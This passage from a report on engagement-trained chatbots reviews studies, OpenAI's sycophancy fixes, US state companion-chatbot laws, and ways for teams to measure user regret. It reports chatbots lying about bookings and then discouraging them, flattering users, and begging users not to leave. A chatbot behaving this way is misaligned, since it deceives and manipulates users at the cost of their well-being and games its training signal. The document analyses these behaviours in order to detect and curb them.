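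Few of the studies test engagement training itself. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users. Meta trained chatbots to earn hearts and to give engaging replies, and tested them on the public, but Han and colleagues and Nie and colleagues do not report whether users' well-being changed. The loneliness experiments and the OpenAI and MIT trial test the effects of using chatbots and of differences in the chatbots' manner. Kirk and colleagues come closest to testing how engagement training affects users, because they varied a trait that it might strengthen and measured people's health. A direct test would randomly assign people to chatbots with and without engagement training and follow their well-being for months.

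### What developers and lawmakers have changed

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems such as sycophancy, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give more weight to feedback from people who try a model by hand. In March 2026, however, Nie and colleagues still described Meta's goal as raising engagement.

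American states have begun to restrict some ways of keeping chatbot users engaged, mainly when those users are children. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The twelve states' laws mostly cover telling users they are talking to a machine, protecting minors, responding to crises and preventing chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

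A Washington State law limits the techniques chatbots can use to engage minors. Washington State Legislature's *HB 2225*, as introduced, would have required operators to prohibit "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors, such as prompting them to return for companionship or praising them excessively. The amended text, Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225*, requires "reasonable measures" to prohibit techniques that start or prolong an emotional relationship. This requirement applies when the operator knows the user is a minor or aims the chatbot at minors. The governor signed the law on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026).

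Oregon's law prohibits a chatbot from producing a message that "simulates emotional distress" when a minor wants to end a conversation, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). That would probably rule out one of the farewell messages in the 2025 experiment, in which the chatbot begged the user not to leave, saying it needed them. The rule may not cover the "one more thing" message, which kept people much longer and expressed no distress.

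California and New York went further in the autumn of 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California's new laws limit chatbot sessions for children. Operators in California must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, according to Eichen and Leong (2026) in *Adam's Law*. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the governor signed a law on 28 October banning twelve categories of chatbot features for minors from 1 January 2027. The banned features include flattery and simulated emotional relationships, according to Popular AI (2026) in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*.

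These rules target particular behaviours, so a developer could follow them all and still train a chatbot to maximise use. The chatbot might then learn a method the rules don't cover, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbot began discouraging bookings when it could no longer lie about them. Rules for minors also don't protect vulnerable adults.

### Measures a team could add

A team can measure endorsement by asking a random sample of users, a day and a month after a conversation, whether it was a good use of their time and whether they wish they had stopped sooner. The sample should include people who have left the app, since they may have the most to regret. The team should then read the conversations that people rated highly at the time but later regretted, because these show what the original ratings missed.

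Such a survey needs many answers. Suppose 10 percent of users regret a conversation with the current version. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 12 percent, the team needs about 3,800 answers for each version. If one user in ten replies, the team has to send 38,000 invitations per version. To check for bias in who replies, the team should offer to pay some non-respondents for answers and compare these with the original answers.

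Tests should also run longer. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the relationship-seeking chatbots' advantage in engagement shrank by about 0.36 points per session. At that rate, it would have been about 9.5 points after five sessions, more than twice what remained after twenty. A seven-day A/B test like Meta's could therefore miss most of the decline. The team could keep a small random group of users on the old version for several months and compare their later ratings with those of users on the new version.

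A new version of a chatbot can harm a few users while barely changing the average rating. If it leads 2 percent of users to rate their conversations two points lower on a five-point scale, the average falls by only 0.04. With ratings as variable as those from Gunrock's users, detecting that drop would take about 19,000 conversations per version. The team should therefore track the share of very low ratings as well as the average. If the chatbot remembers its users, the team should also send it the same message with different user histories and check whether it gives worse advice to people who seem lonely or easily led.

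Responses to farewells are easier to test. A team could send each new version 200 goodbyes, as the 2025 audit did for each app, and count the replies that try to stop the user from leaving. The team should fix this behaviour before release, even if such replies raise engagement.

The team should first use delayed ratings to decide which versions to release, and train on them only with caution. A delayed rating is still a proxy, and a chatbot trained on it might learn to persuade people that their time had been well spent. Delayed ratings also don't reflect mistakes that people never discover, so the team still needs experts to check the chatbot's advice.
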